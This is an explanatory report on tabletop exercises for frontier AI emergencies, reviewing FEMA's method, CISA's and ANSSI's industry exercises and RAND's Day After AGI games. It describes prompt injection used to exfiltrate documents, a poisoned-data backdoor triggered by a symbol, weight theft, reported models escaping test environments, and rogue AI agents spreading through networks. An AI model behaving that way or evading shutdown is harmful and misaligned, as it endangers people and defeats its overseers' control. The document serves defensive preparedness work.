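# Tabletop exercises for frontier AI incidents such as stolen model weights

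## What a tabletop exercise is, and why AI incidents need their own

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a hypothetical emergency. Participants, in their own jobs or in assigned roles, decide how they would respond as a scenario unfolds, but they don't carry out those decisions. Hospitals, fire services and companies routinely run such exercises. Since 2024, governments, think tanks and AI companies have begun to run them for AI emergencies, such as thieves copying a company's most capable model or a model starting to operate outside its developer's control.

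The usual reference for running a tabletop exercise is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), in which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out principles for planning, conducting and evaluating exercises of every kind. The programme is still in use. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA proposed to extend the programme's reporting forms, which certain federal grants require state, local and tribal governments to file.

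### Tabletops, drills, full-scale exercises and games

FEMA divides exercises into those that people talk through, such as tabletops, and those that they carry out. In a drill, one organisation practises one function, such as evacuating a building. In a functional exercise, managers work in real time, but the crews they send out are imaginary. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies bring people and equipment to a site and act as if the event were real. The California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* gives the example of firefighters decontaminating mock victims.

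In NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, participants carry out their response to a digital emergency. According to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), about 1,800 soldiers and civilians spent seven days defending virtual copies of their own countries' systems against a team of NATO hackers. A map turned red wherever the hackers had crippled a virtual energy grid. One of Ireland's two teams was shown in red for 10 or 15 minutes before it recovered. In a tabletop exercise, a player can say that his staff would isolate the affected systems, but nobody can test whether they could or how long it would take. But a tabletop quickly gets to questions of authority, such as who may order the isolation, who bears the cost, and who tells the public.

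The competitive wargame is more similar to a tabletop exercise, and people often use the two terms loosely. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* defines a game as an exercise in which two or more teams usually compete, under rules and data that determine the results of their moves. Players in a tabletop mostly work on the same problem together, while a facilitator moves events along. A basic tabletop has a fixed scenario and a list of problems for the group to work through. The distinction from a wargame is less clear in more advanced tabletops, where scripted messages change the scenario and the players' decisions affect what happens next. In RAND's Day After format, which is of this advanced kind, officials face a crisis over two or more turns and then ask what they should have done earlier.

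### The parts of an exercise

FEMA's examples involve a hazardous materials spill in an imaginary Central City. The same spill can serve as an example for all the parts. The lorry, the school and the clock times below are only illustrative.

An exercise starts from an objective, which under HSEEP must be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, Central City's staff must send a public alert through the city's notification system within 15 minutes of first hearing of a spill, as the communications annex of the city's emergency plan requires. An observer can time this with a watch. After setting the objective, the planners write the scenario, a sequence of events in which players can meet or miss it. In this example, a tanker lorry overturns near a school at 8.40 in the morning.

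The scenario comes in turns, each with its own date, facts and decisions. In one example, the first turn starts at 8.40 with an unidentified liquid on the road. The second starts at noon, when the hospital is filling up and the mayor has to speak to the press.

Within a turn, the organisers use injects, pieces of new information that force a decision. In Central City, for example, the notification system goes down. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes a consultant to energy companies whose injects include a chief information officer stuck in an elevator, which removes the one person everybody had planned to ask. Planners of larger exercises also prepare contingency injects for when players fail to do what the objective needs. If nobody in Central City thinks of sending an alert, a reporter calls to ask why there was none.

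The facilitator presents the scenario and keeps the discussion on the objective. When the fire chief and the police chief start arguing about road closures, she asks which of them sends the alert. The control team releases the injects, answers factual questions and plays the parties who are not in the room. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* describes a controller in a field exercise who walked alongside a hazardous materials crew and told them what their instruments would have read. Controllers do the same job in a tabletop exercise, where they have to know the answer when a player asks what the liquid is. The exercise can only be as well informed as its control team, which is a much bigger concern for an AI incident than for a chemical spill.

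Note-takers record what people say so the facilitator can listen and ask follow-up questions. One entry for Central City might read, "Alert approved at 9.02, after 22 minutes, because nobody knew who could sign." HSEEP has evaluators and note-takers observe without attributing remarks to individuals, and facilitators remind players that nobody is at fault, because officials who fear blame will hide the gaps the organisers want to find.

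As soon as play ends, the players hold a closing discussion, which FEMA calls a hotwash, while they still remember what they did and why. Central City's duty officer admits that she waited for a signature the plan does not require. Her admission goes into the after-action report, the written account of what players did, what was missing and what should change. A good report also identifies the causes of a fault. In this case, the alert was late because staff believed that only the mayor could approve it, and they believed that because no one had trained them on the annex.

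The last step is a list of corrections. FEMA wants each one to have an owner, a deadline and somebody to track it until it is done. Its own sample is a little weak on ownership. In the sample, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to spills, with the planning complete by 1 September 2020. The only owner listed is "Central City", but a named official, such as a deputy fire chief, would be easier to hold to account at a progress meeting.

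### Four purposes, and why the purpose comes first

Hurley reports that when a client requests a tabletop exercise, Howard Foard, who directs wargaming and exercises at the contractor Booz Allen, asks why they want one. The question is useful because the same exercise can serve quite different purposes.

If an organisation wants to test a plan it already has, the plan determines nearly all of the exercise's design. The players are the people named in the plan, the scenario has to include the events that trigger it, and evaluators compare what players do with what the plan requires. Central City's 15-minute alert is a test of this kind.

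An organisation may instead have no plan and want to find out what plan it needs. In that case a scoring sheet does harm, because nobody yet knows the right answers. The organisers do better to leave the decisions open, invite people senior enough to commission a plan afterwards, and have the note-takers record each time a player needs a legal power, a fact or a telephone number that isn't available.

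If the aim is training, the participants should be the people who would be on duty in a real incident, including deputies, and the facilitator should be willing to stop, explain and repeat a turn. If the aim is to build contacts, the choice of participants matters most. A mediocre scenario will do, provided that the people who would need each other in a crisis meet and exchange phone numbers.

An exercise can serve several of these purposes at once, but they conflict. An executive is unlikely to admit ignorance in front of a regulator who is scoring her, so a strict test is a poor way to build trust. The purpose also changes the design, even within one company and one scenario. A security researcher told Hurley that organisers who don't settle on a purpose end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". In Foard's sample objectives for a ransomware exercise, technical staff practise their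 documented procedures while observers note where they improvise, and executives decide whether to pay and whether the attack is material. The technical staff need their manuals and realistic details of the intrusion, while the executives need a deadline and a lawyer.

Whether a tabletop is the right exercise also depends on the purpose. Under HSEEP, planners choose a discussion-based exercise to review a new policy or plan, and an operations-based exercise to find out whether responders can implement it. A tabletop can therefore test a plan only in part. It can reveal that the plan names the wrong person, or that the right person has never read it, but not that equipment the plan relies on, such as a pump, is broken.

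### What sets AI incidents apart

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies guard their weights closely, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps moving, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

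A frontier AI incident is an event that causes or threatens serious harm because someone steals or misuses a frontier model, or because the model acts outside its developer's control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Incidents worth rehearsing can start much smaller. For example, a theft of model weights may not have harmed anyone by the end of the first day.

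Frontier AI incidents differ from spills, floods and ordinary cyberattacks in several ways that affect how an exercise should be designed. One is that a private company holds most of the information and tools needed to respond. Firefighters bring their own instruments to a spill, but when something goes wrong with a frontier model, the access logs, the test results and the engineers who understand them are all at the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that a handful of frontier labs hold much of the most security-critical knowledge, with few established channels for sharing it. The containment steps it lists for AI providers include revoking customers' access, isolating the servers that run the model and rolling back to an earlier version. Officials can request these steps, or perhaps order them, but cannot carry them out themselves.

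Governments rely on companies in other emergencies too. Ireland's team at Cyber Coalition, for example, included 18 people from the ESB, the electricity utility. But governments depend much more on the company in an AI incident. Officials can see a power cut for themselves, whereas outsiders cannot easily tell from a developer's statements whether its safeguards are in place, as the World Internet Conference points out. If the company doesn't take part in the exercise, the control team has to guess its answers.

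Stolen weights also can't be recovered, unlike a spill, which a crew can dam and pump up. The thief can run the weights wherever he has chips, and can copy them again. The developer's off switches work only on computers the developer controls. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. Players who are used to emergencies that end in recovery have to plan for a permanent loss.

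The cause may be unclear as well. People who respond to cyberattacks are used to not knowing whether a state or a criminal gang is behind an intrusion. With AI, the model itself could also be the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from October 2026, mentions OpenAI models that escaped their test environments, and a startup whose kill switch failed to stop an agent. Who takes charge depends on the cause. Diplomats and intelligence services deal with a foreign state, and the police deal with a gang. If the model is the cause, there is nobody to arrest or deter, and engineers are probably the most useful people in the room. Players may have to act before they know the cause.

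There are also few plans to test. Gekker and colleagues found that established incident response procedures cover data leaks and privacy breaches, but largely don't cover model theft or misalignment incidents (in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend). Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. In the United States, CNAS (2025), a security think tank, called the federal AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that leaves implementation and authority unresolved. China has gone further on paper. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls it the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at national level, with a February 2025 emergency plan that lists AI security. But listing AI security falls short of a playbook that tells each agency what to do, in which order and on what trigger.

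In the broadest count, the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that around 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for responding to and recovering from AI incidents. Only seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The assessors used public information, so they would have missed any classified plans, and the true figures may be somewhat higher.

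There are still reasons to doubt that AI incidents need separate exercises. HSEEP is meant for all hazards, and the same few officials already rehearse for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important priorities. Some of the authors also have a stake in the matter through Irregular, a security company that sells services to frontier labs.

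The doubt is fair about the method, since the parts listed above need no rewriting for AI, but the participants and the scenario do have to change. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that a government without a tailored plan would fall back on cyber crisis arrangements that suit neither the threats nor the parties involved, and that AI companies and data centre operators should be included. A general cyber exercise does not necessarily fill this gap. At Cyber Coalition in December 2026, when AI-driven hacking was in the news daily, The Irish Times found the technology "oddly peripheral to the action".

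Because few plans for AI incidents exist to be tested, tabletops are mostly useful for now for working out what a plan should contain and for meeting the people who would carry it out. Developers could make this easier. OpenAI told reporters that its teams already work through a range of scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI companies, proposes that developers give governments the detailed accounts this analysis produces of how losses could occur, for use in tabletops. The control team would then have less to make up.

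## Cyber agencies' exercises with companies in the room: the United States in 2024 and France in 2025

On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies about AI security incidents. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a much larger exercise on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. In both, people from industry played their own roles, so the control team didn't have to guess how a company would react. But the agencies mostly rehearsed attacks on organisations that use AI, and such attacks differ a good deal from the theft of a frontier model.

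### The exercises in Reston and San Francisco

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership for planning with industry, ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA named 13 of the companies that took part. Five were security firms (Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, Cranium, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence), and the rest were OpenAI, Scale AI, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. Government participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the defence and justice departments. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, 15 companies took part in all, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

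OpenAI was the only company on CISA's list whose main business was training frontier models. CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, though its list ended with unnamed "other leading technology firms". Several of the security firms, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, specialise in protecting AI systems. The group was well suited to an exercise about a hack of a company's AI product, but it would have been poorly suited to one about a theft from a frontier developer, because hardly anyone there could have explained from experience how such a company stores its weights and who can cut off access to them.

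The simulated incident was a cyberattack on an "AI-enabled system". Palo Alto Networks described it as the compromise of a critical AI system, and CyberScoop reported that it had three modules. Players had to work out what counts as an AI-related incident, what information they would need to share, and how industry and government could best work together.

CISA already had a rough idea of what counts as an incident. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the JCDC, told CyberScoop that an attack could endanger the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. He added that part of the work was agreeing on a vocabulary with companies that were new to the field. His description is broad enough to include stolen weights, but a company that watches only for malfunctions would miss a theft, because the model keeps working normally for its owner and customers after it is copied. The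 description fits less well when a model acts outside its developer's control, because there may be no attacker.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists similarly open objectives for both of the agency's exercises. CISA wanted to explore ways to share information, examine how companies respond to an incident with several stages, and identify weak points in the response plans of industry and government. It also wanted to assess what government, industry and foreign partners needed and what they could offer each other. These objectives were not measurable in the way FEMA's programme requires, but they suited an agency that was still working out its plan.

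The clearest gain was in contacts between government and the companies. In *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA learn whom to call at the companies after an AI incident, and the companies learn whom to call in government. This is a modest gain, but useful because the field has few established channels. Contacts go out of date as people change jobs, so an agency has to repeat the exercise regularly to keep the benefit.

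There is much less public evidence about what went wrong in Reston. Ten of the companies praised the exercise in statements for CISA's press release, but none mentioned a problem that other organisers could learn from, such as a confused handover or a missing phone number. Some of these companies also sell products to customers worried about such incidents, so their praise isn't strong evidence.

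The follow-up took place at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Scale AI's *Scale Hosts JCDC.AI Cyber TTX* reports that more than 90 experts attended, including people from the financial sector. This time CISA tested a draft playbook on AI companies together with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own operations. Bringing suppliers and customers together was an improvement, because a bank may assume that its AI supplier would spot an attack while the supplier assumes that the bank is watching its own systems. A joint exercise is an easy way to discover the mistake. CISA's summary of the series does not report how the draft playbook performed.

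### The playbook and the Traffic Light Protocol

CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. In it, CISA asks companies that develop, supply or use AI systems to voluntarily share information, through the JCDC, about incidents and vulnerabilities affecting those systems. The agency also explains what it may do with the information, such as working on it with other agencies, companies and foreign partners. Some laws require certain companies to report certain incidents, but the playbook adds no reporting requirement.

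Because the playbook focuses on sharing information, it is narrower than a full response plan, which would also name the person who isolates the servers and set the point at which a hacking case becomes a national emergency. CISA had reason to start with information, since officials can't help contain an attack they don't know about. But a company can follow the playbook fully without telling the government anything.

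Companies that do share information can limit who sees it by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels common among security teams worldwide. The protocol also governed what participants in CISA's exercises could repeat outside. The sender picks the label. Red restricts information to the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with its clients on a need-to-know basis, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green lets them share it with the wider community of defenders but not in public, and clear removes all limits.

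After a theft of weights, the labels would affect who could be told what. A developer that finds an intruder on the servers holding its best model might put a green label on the intruder's network addresses, so that rival developers can search their logs for them, and a red label on the news that the model may be gone. Under a strict reading, the official who receives that news would need the developer's permission before briefing her own director. An exercise could measure how long it takes to get that permission overnight.

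The protocol is a professional convention with no legal force of its own, so it won't protect a company if a customer or shareholder sues over what the company disclosed. American companies depend on a statute for that protection.

### The law behind voluntary sharing in the United States

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that the Act set up a voluntary process through which companies and the federal government exchange defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as an address from which attacks come. The Act also allows companies to monitor their own networks for security purposes whatever other laws say, and protects them from liability for doing so. A company that shares information under the Act's rules keeps any legal privilege it has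 over that information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act provides an antitrust exemption, which matters when competitors talk to each other, and confidential treatment for commercial information that a company gives the government.

These protections cover some information about an AI incident more clearly than the rest. The Act's definition of an indicator includes a description of information that an attacker has taken, so a developer could probably report stolen weights under it. But officials would also quickly want to know what an attacker could do with the model. The results of the developer's tests for dangerous abilities are not obviously threat indicators, so a cautious lawyer might withhold them.

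The Act's future is also uncertain. Congress wrote it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it until the end of January 2026. After a second brief lapse, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February 2026 that applied retroactively from the original expiry date and lasted until the end of September 2026. Federal News Network reported in *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that Congress then put another extension into a stopgap funding bill, and that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

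The Act's current extension ends on 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a statutory definition of AI. In early November the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version, after a vote to start debate failed in July.

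It isn't clear how much a lapse matters. Thirty-five business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty, but *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (Computer Weekly, 2026) found that the first lapse seemed to have only a limited effect on how much companies shared. That lapse was short, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the Act, so it is weak evidence about a permanent expiry. A frontier developer would also have far more to lose by admitting a theft than a bank has by forwarding a suspicious address. An organiser could test the effect by setting a scenario on a day when the Act has lapsed and seeing whether the developer's lawyers let anybody contact people outside the company.

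In June 2026 the administration ordered another channel between companies and government. The executive order (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director. Gold Eagle coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, verifies them, and decides which to fix first. Companies take part voluntarily. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that another section of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models.

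Gold Eagle depends on the same uncertain law. In a letter that Federal News Network quotes, industry associations wrote that the administration had made this clear, and that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 Act. The clearinghouse finds and repairs holes in everybody's software, whereas the players in Reston practised responding to an attack on an AI system. Its work has become more urgent now that AI models are so good at finding such holes, and it could make it harder to break into a frontier developer. But the order's list of tasks for the clearinghouse doesn't include helping a developer after a break-in.

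### The French exercise at the AI Action Summit

The French exercise is much easier to study, because ANSSI published the scenario, the questions, the participants' answers and a full after-action report. That report, *AI & Cyber* (2025), reports that more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, along with 50 facilitators and observers. They came from over 70 companies, including large technology firms and start-ups. ANSSI did not list the companies, but a few announced that they planned to take part, including the consultancy Wavestone in *AI Action Summit 2025*. The exercise was held at Campus Cyber, a centre in Paris that brings security companies and public bodies together.

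ANSSI held the exercise because AI and cybersecurity experts were not working together enough. It wanted to spread good practice for handling attacks on AI systems, get the two professions talking, and explore what organisations could share in a serious incident. It therefore mixed the professions evenly across the crisis rooms. Each room had two facilitators, one from crisis management and one from AI security. This is a good way to avoid an ill-informed control team, since a general crisis manager would struggle if a player asked how someone could tamper with a model.

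The scenario comes from a slide deck for facilitators, also titled *AI & Cyber* (2025). All the trouble starts at one fictional AI supplier. The company offers a popular open-source model for office work, such as summarising emails and searching documents, and also sells proprietary models that it adapts to particular tasks. The attack has three phases:

- **Pre-positioning.** Before play begins, a state-sponsored group breaks into the supplier's network, moves from system to system and reaches the data that the supplier uses to train its models. The players don't know about this.
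- **Opportunistic attackers.** Researchers have found a vulnerability in the open-source office model and made it public. Criminals exploit it through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into what an AI assistant reads so that it obeys the attacker. In this way they get confidential documents out of several companies, including a fictional financial firm called NovaTrade Capital, and the documents later appear online.
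- **The state-sponsored attacker.** The group has poisoned the training data of a proprietary model, and the supplier has unknowingly delivered that model to the fictional Northgate airport, where it analyses video from the security cameras. The model behaves normally until a camera picks up a particular symbol. The symbol triggers the hidden behaviour, the system raises a false alarm, and the airport gradually evacuates.

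The two kinds of model leave the victims with different problems. NovaTrade could have inspected its open-source model and read the public warning, but it had to notice the warning and act on it. Northgate depends on a supplier that doesn't know it has an intruder. According to ANSSI's summary of the discussions, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, participants saw openness as an advantage of open-source models but thought attackers might exploit their flaws sooner.

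ANSSI didn't think the airport attack was very likely. In a press release the next day, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the agency wrote that ordinary cyberattacks, such as hijacking an administrator's account, remained the most credible threat to AI systems. It described a similar case, the poisoning of a warehouse's video surveillance, as particularly complex and requiring a great deal of preparation. The airport attack was still a reasonable choice for an exercise meant to teach security staff how AI systems differ from other software, but an organisation deciding how to spend its security budget should give more weight to the NovaTrade half.

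Eleven guiding questions accompanied the injects. Some were about decisions that people face in a crisis, such as what to do first, how to isolate the compromised system and how to assess the effect on important customers. Others were about general policy, such as how to choose between an open-source and a proprietary model. The afternoon was therefore partly a tabletop exercise and partly a workshop, and it did not test a particular plan.

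The discussions still produced some practical advice. Participants widely agreed that the first step is to disconnect the compromised system from the internet but leave it switched on, because switching it off can destroy evidence. They also found that patching, the usual remedy for a software flaw, often doesn't work for a model. Retraining is expensive, and changing the model may disrupt the adjustments customers have made to their own versions. Their alternatives were to add stronger filters around the model, replace it temporarily with another, or adjust some of its weights. It can also be hard to find the word, phrase or image that triggers the bad behaviour, so a supplier may have to warn customers before it can tell them what to look for.

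It was also difficult to tell an attack from a malfunction, since either a hostile state or a bad model could have caused Northgate's false alarm. Participants wanted teams of security staff, AI engineers and lawyers to investigate such cases. ANSSI also concluded that organisations should be able to manage without an AI component for a long time, because an investigation may not restore confidence in it quickly.

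The published summary contradicts itself on whether AI needs its own crisis management. It begins with the view that existing strategies need a significant overhaul rather than adaptation, but concludes that there is no need to rethink them completely. Perhaps different groups reached different answers and the editors merged their notes. If so, recording the disagreement would have been more useful, because whether to write a separate AI plan is one of the first decisions an organisation has to make.

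The recommendations have a similar weakness. ANSSI said that they bind neither the participants nor the organisers, and it did not assign the owners and deadlines that FEMA asks for. They do include sensible measures, such as manual fallbacks for critical processes, and are grouped into governance, protection, defence and resilience. ANSSI also listed 57 press articles among the exercise's key figures, but press coverage is not evidence of readiness.

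The most lasting product may be the exercise kit, which ANSSI released in English for any organisation to use. It includes the scenario, the questions, a guide for players and a briefing for facilitators. CISA has also published the Reston scenario, but the French kit includes the participants' answers, so a company can run the same afternoon exercise with its own staff and compare their answers with the originals.

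### Where the theft of weights appears

Weight theft is a minor topic in the French documents. ANSSI's report recommends securing weights against manipulation and unauthorised extraction. In the summary of the discussions, participants briefly mention theft when discussing protected hardware environments for running models, and they list attacks that extract proprietary knowledge among the risks a crisis plan should cover. No model is copied in the scenario, and none of the eleven questions is about how to respond if that happens. CISA's announcement of the Reston exercise and its summary of the series don't mention weight theft. The agency describes incidents involving AI-enabled systems, and for the San Francisco exercise it added companies that use AI in critical infrastructure.

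This choice is defensible. A national cyber agency has to serve the many companies that use AI in offices, banks and airports as well as the very few that train frontier models. If ordinary attacks are also the most likely, as ANSSI believes, its exercise covered the incidents that most participants would face.

The remedies that players practised would be little help after a theft of model weights. Northgate can turn off the video analysis, send guards to the gates and wait for a clean model. NovaTrade can disconnect its assistant and warn its clients. A developer has no comparable way to stop a thief from running a copy. The early work of preserving evidence, telling an attack from a fault and knowing whom to call would still apply.

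A facilitator could easily adapt the French scenario to cover model theft. Its state-sponsored group is already inside the supplier's network before play begins, so the group could copy the proprietary model instead of poisoning it. NovaTrade and Northgate would then have almost nothing to do on the first day, and the supplier and the government would make nearly every decision.

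## RAND's exercises for the US National Security Council

RAND, a nonprofit research institute in California that has long worked for the US armed forces, runs exercises that rehearse the government's response to an AI emergency. By the spring of 2025, it was having participants play the president's most senior security advisers and presenting them with crises such as a deadly cyberattack by an unknown attacker. The players represent government departments and companies do not take part, unlike in the CISA and ANSSI exercises, where companies discussed what their own staff would do.

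### The Day After format

RAND first used the format to study nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of such weapons would affect American strategy. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and research organisations in Washington. The scenarios covered the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. Teams worked out how the United States should respond, and after each series RAND wrote up the issues and options for a hypothetical president.

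RAND used this exploratory project to find out which questions a president would face and how Washington's policy community was inclined to answer them. Most players reluctantly preferred to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises, but they mostly favoured military action in the Middle Eastern and Korean ones, where they saw American interests at risk.

In 1995 RAND applied the format to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise about an imaginary conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in five months and revised along the way. Senior national security officials played alongside people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. The players concluded that the United States might not know that it was under attack, who was attacking or how. They also wanted a single office, close to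 the president, to take charge. Thirty years later, RAND's players again did not know who the attacker was, and the suspects now included AI.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

RAND calls the AI version "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but the term often means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND thought exercises would help. They expect the US government to make AGI policy mainly in response to crises, rather than in advance. If they are right, it is worth finding out before a crisis what officials would need in one.

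Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its actual head.

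In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and answers their questions. The players discuss what the government should be trying to achieve, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes unexpectedly, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

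RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing says otherwise, players assume that politics, technology and computer vulnerabilities are much as they are today. This saves time, because officials can rely on what they already know about their departments. The Robot Insurgency scenario was set sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year after its first run.

Note-takers listen for three things:

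- **Key issues** are the judgements on which the players' advice depends, such as who carried out an attack.
- **Capabilities** are things the players wish the government could do, such as examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly.
- **Playbooks** are the plans they wish somebody had already written.

The note-takers also record needs that a discussion implies but nobody states. For example, if players argue at length about whether anyone can switch off a city's driverless cars, a note-taker may record a missing shutdown capability. This is a sensible way to learn from a hurried conversation, but it means the published lists partly reflect the judgement of RAND's analysts. The Robot Insurgency report contains no votes or scores that readers could use to check the lists.

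The format suits a government that has no plan yet. Exercises are short and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many different groups. Rich Girven, whose team runs the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at roughly 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. But players have only about an hour per turn, including the briefing, for decisions as serious as whether to prepare for war, so they can discover that a question matters but have little time to answer it.

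### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. At the start of the first turn, 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Somebody has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, causing disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

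The second turn takes place a week later. The government has now established that autonomous AI agents (programs that pursue tasks without a person directing each step) carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. They don't communicate with anybody, and their motives are unknown.

#### Why the response depended on the attacker

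In all four runs, the players spent part of the first turn discussing who was most likely responsible. They needed to know because the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible, especially in their implications for relations with China.

Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the government would need China's help within days or hours to lock down networks before the agents spread further. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security.

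A wrong guess about the attacker could harm the United States either way. If it mobilised against China and the culprit was a rogue AI, it would antagonise the country whose help it most needed. If it cooperated with China and China was the culprit, it would give the attacker time and perhaps a view of American defences. These risks were a reason to wait for better evidence, but players also feared further attacks, and said that uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive action.

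The finding that attribution matters is partly a product of the design. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and listed the uncertainty among the decisions for the first turn, so players were bound to talk about it. The more informative result is that they couldn't find a single strong response that would suit every suspect. The difficulty of attribution is also well known outside RAND. Booth and Reddie, who study deterrence through wargames, write in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026) that it is hard to identify a cyberattacker quickly and confidently enough to retaliate.

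RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes a later series in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, in a campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Attribution was again a problem over the seven runs, as players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence soon enough to act.

#### What players would do whoever was responsible

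The Robot Insurgency players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which they would take whoever the attacker was. They would strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and make plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

This list is probably the most practical result of the exercise, because officials could prepare everything on it without deciding who was to blame. The term "no-regret" overstates how safe these actions are, though. Isolating a data centre makes sense whether the attacker is China or a rogue AI, but it could still be a serious mistake if the data centre turns out to be uncompromised and hospitals or banks depend on it. The players had no estimates of the economic and social effects of their emergency measures, and asked for them.

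The players also had no list of which computer-controlled machines to shut down first. In every run, they wondered whether the government could carry out a large shutdown at all, and they wanted options for switching off only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which those were. For infrastructure, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which was too general for setting priorities.

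Once the players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They asked for diplomats to set up a private channel to China before any crisis, and for backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate a response.

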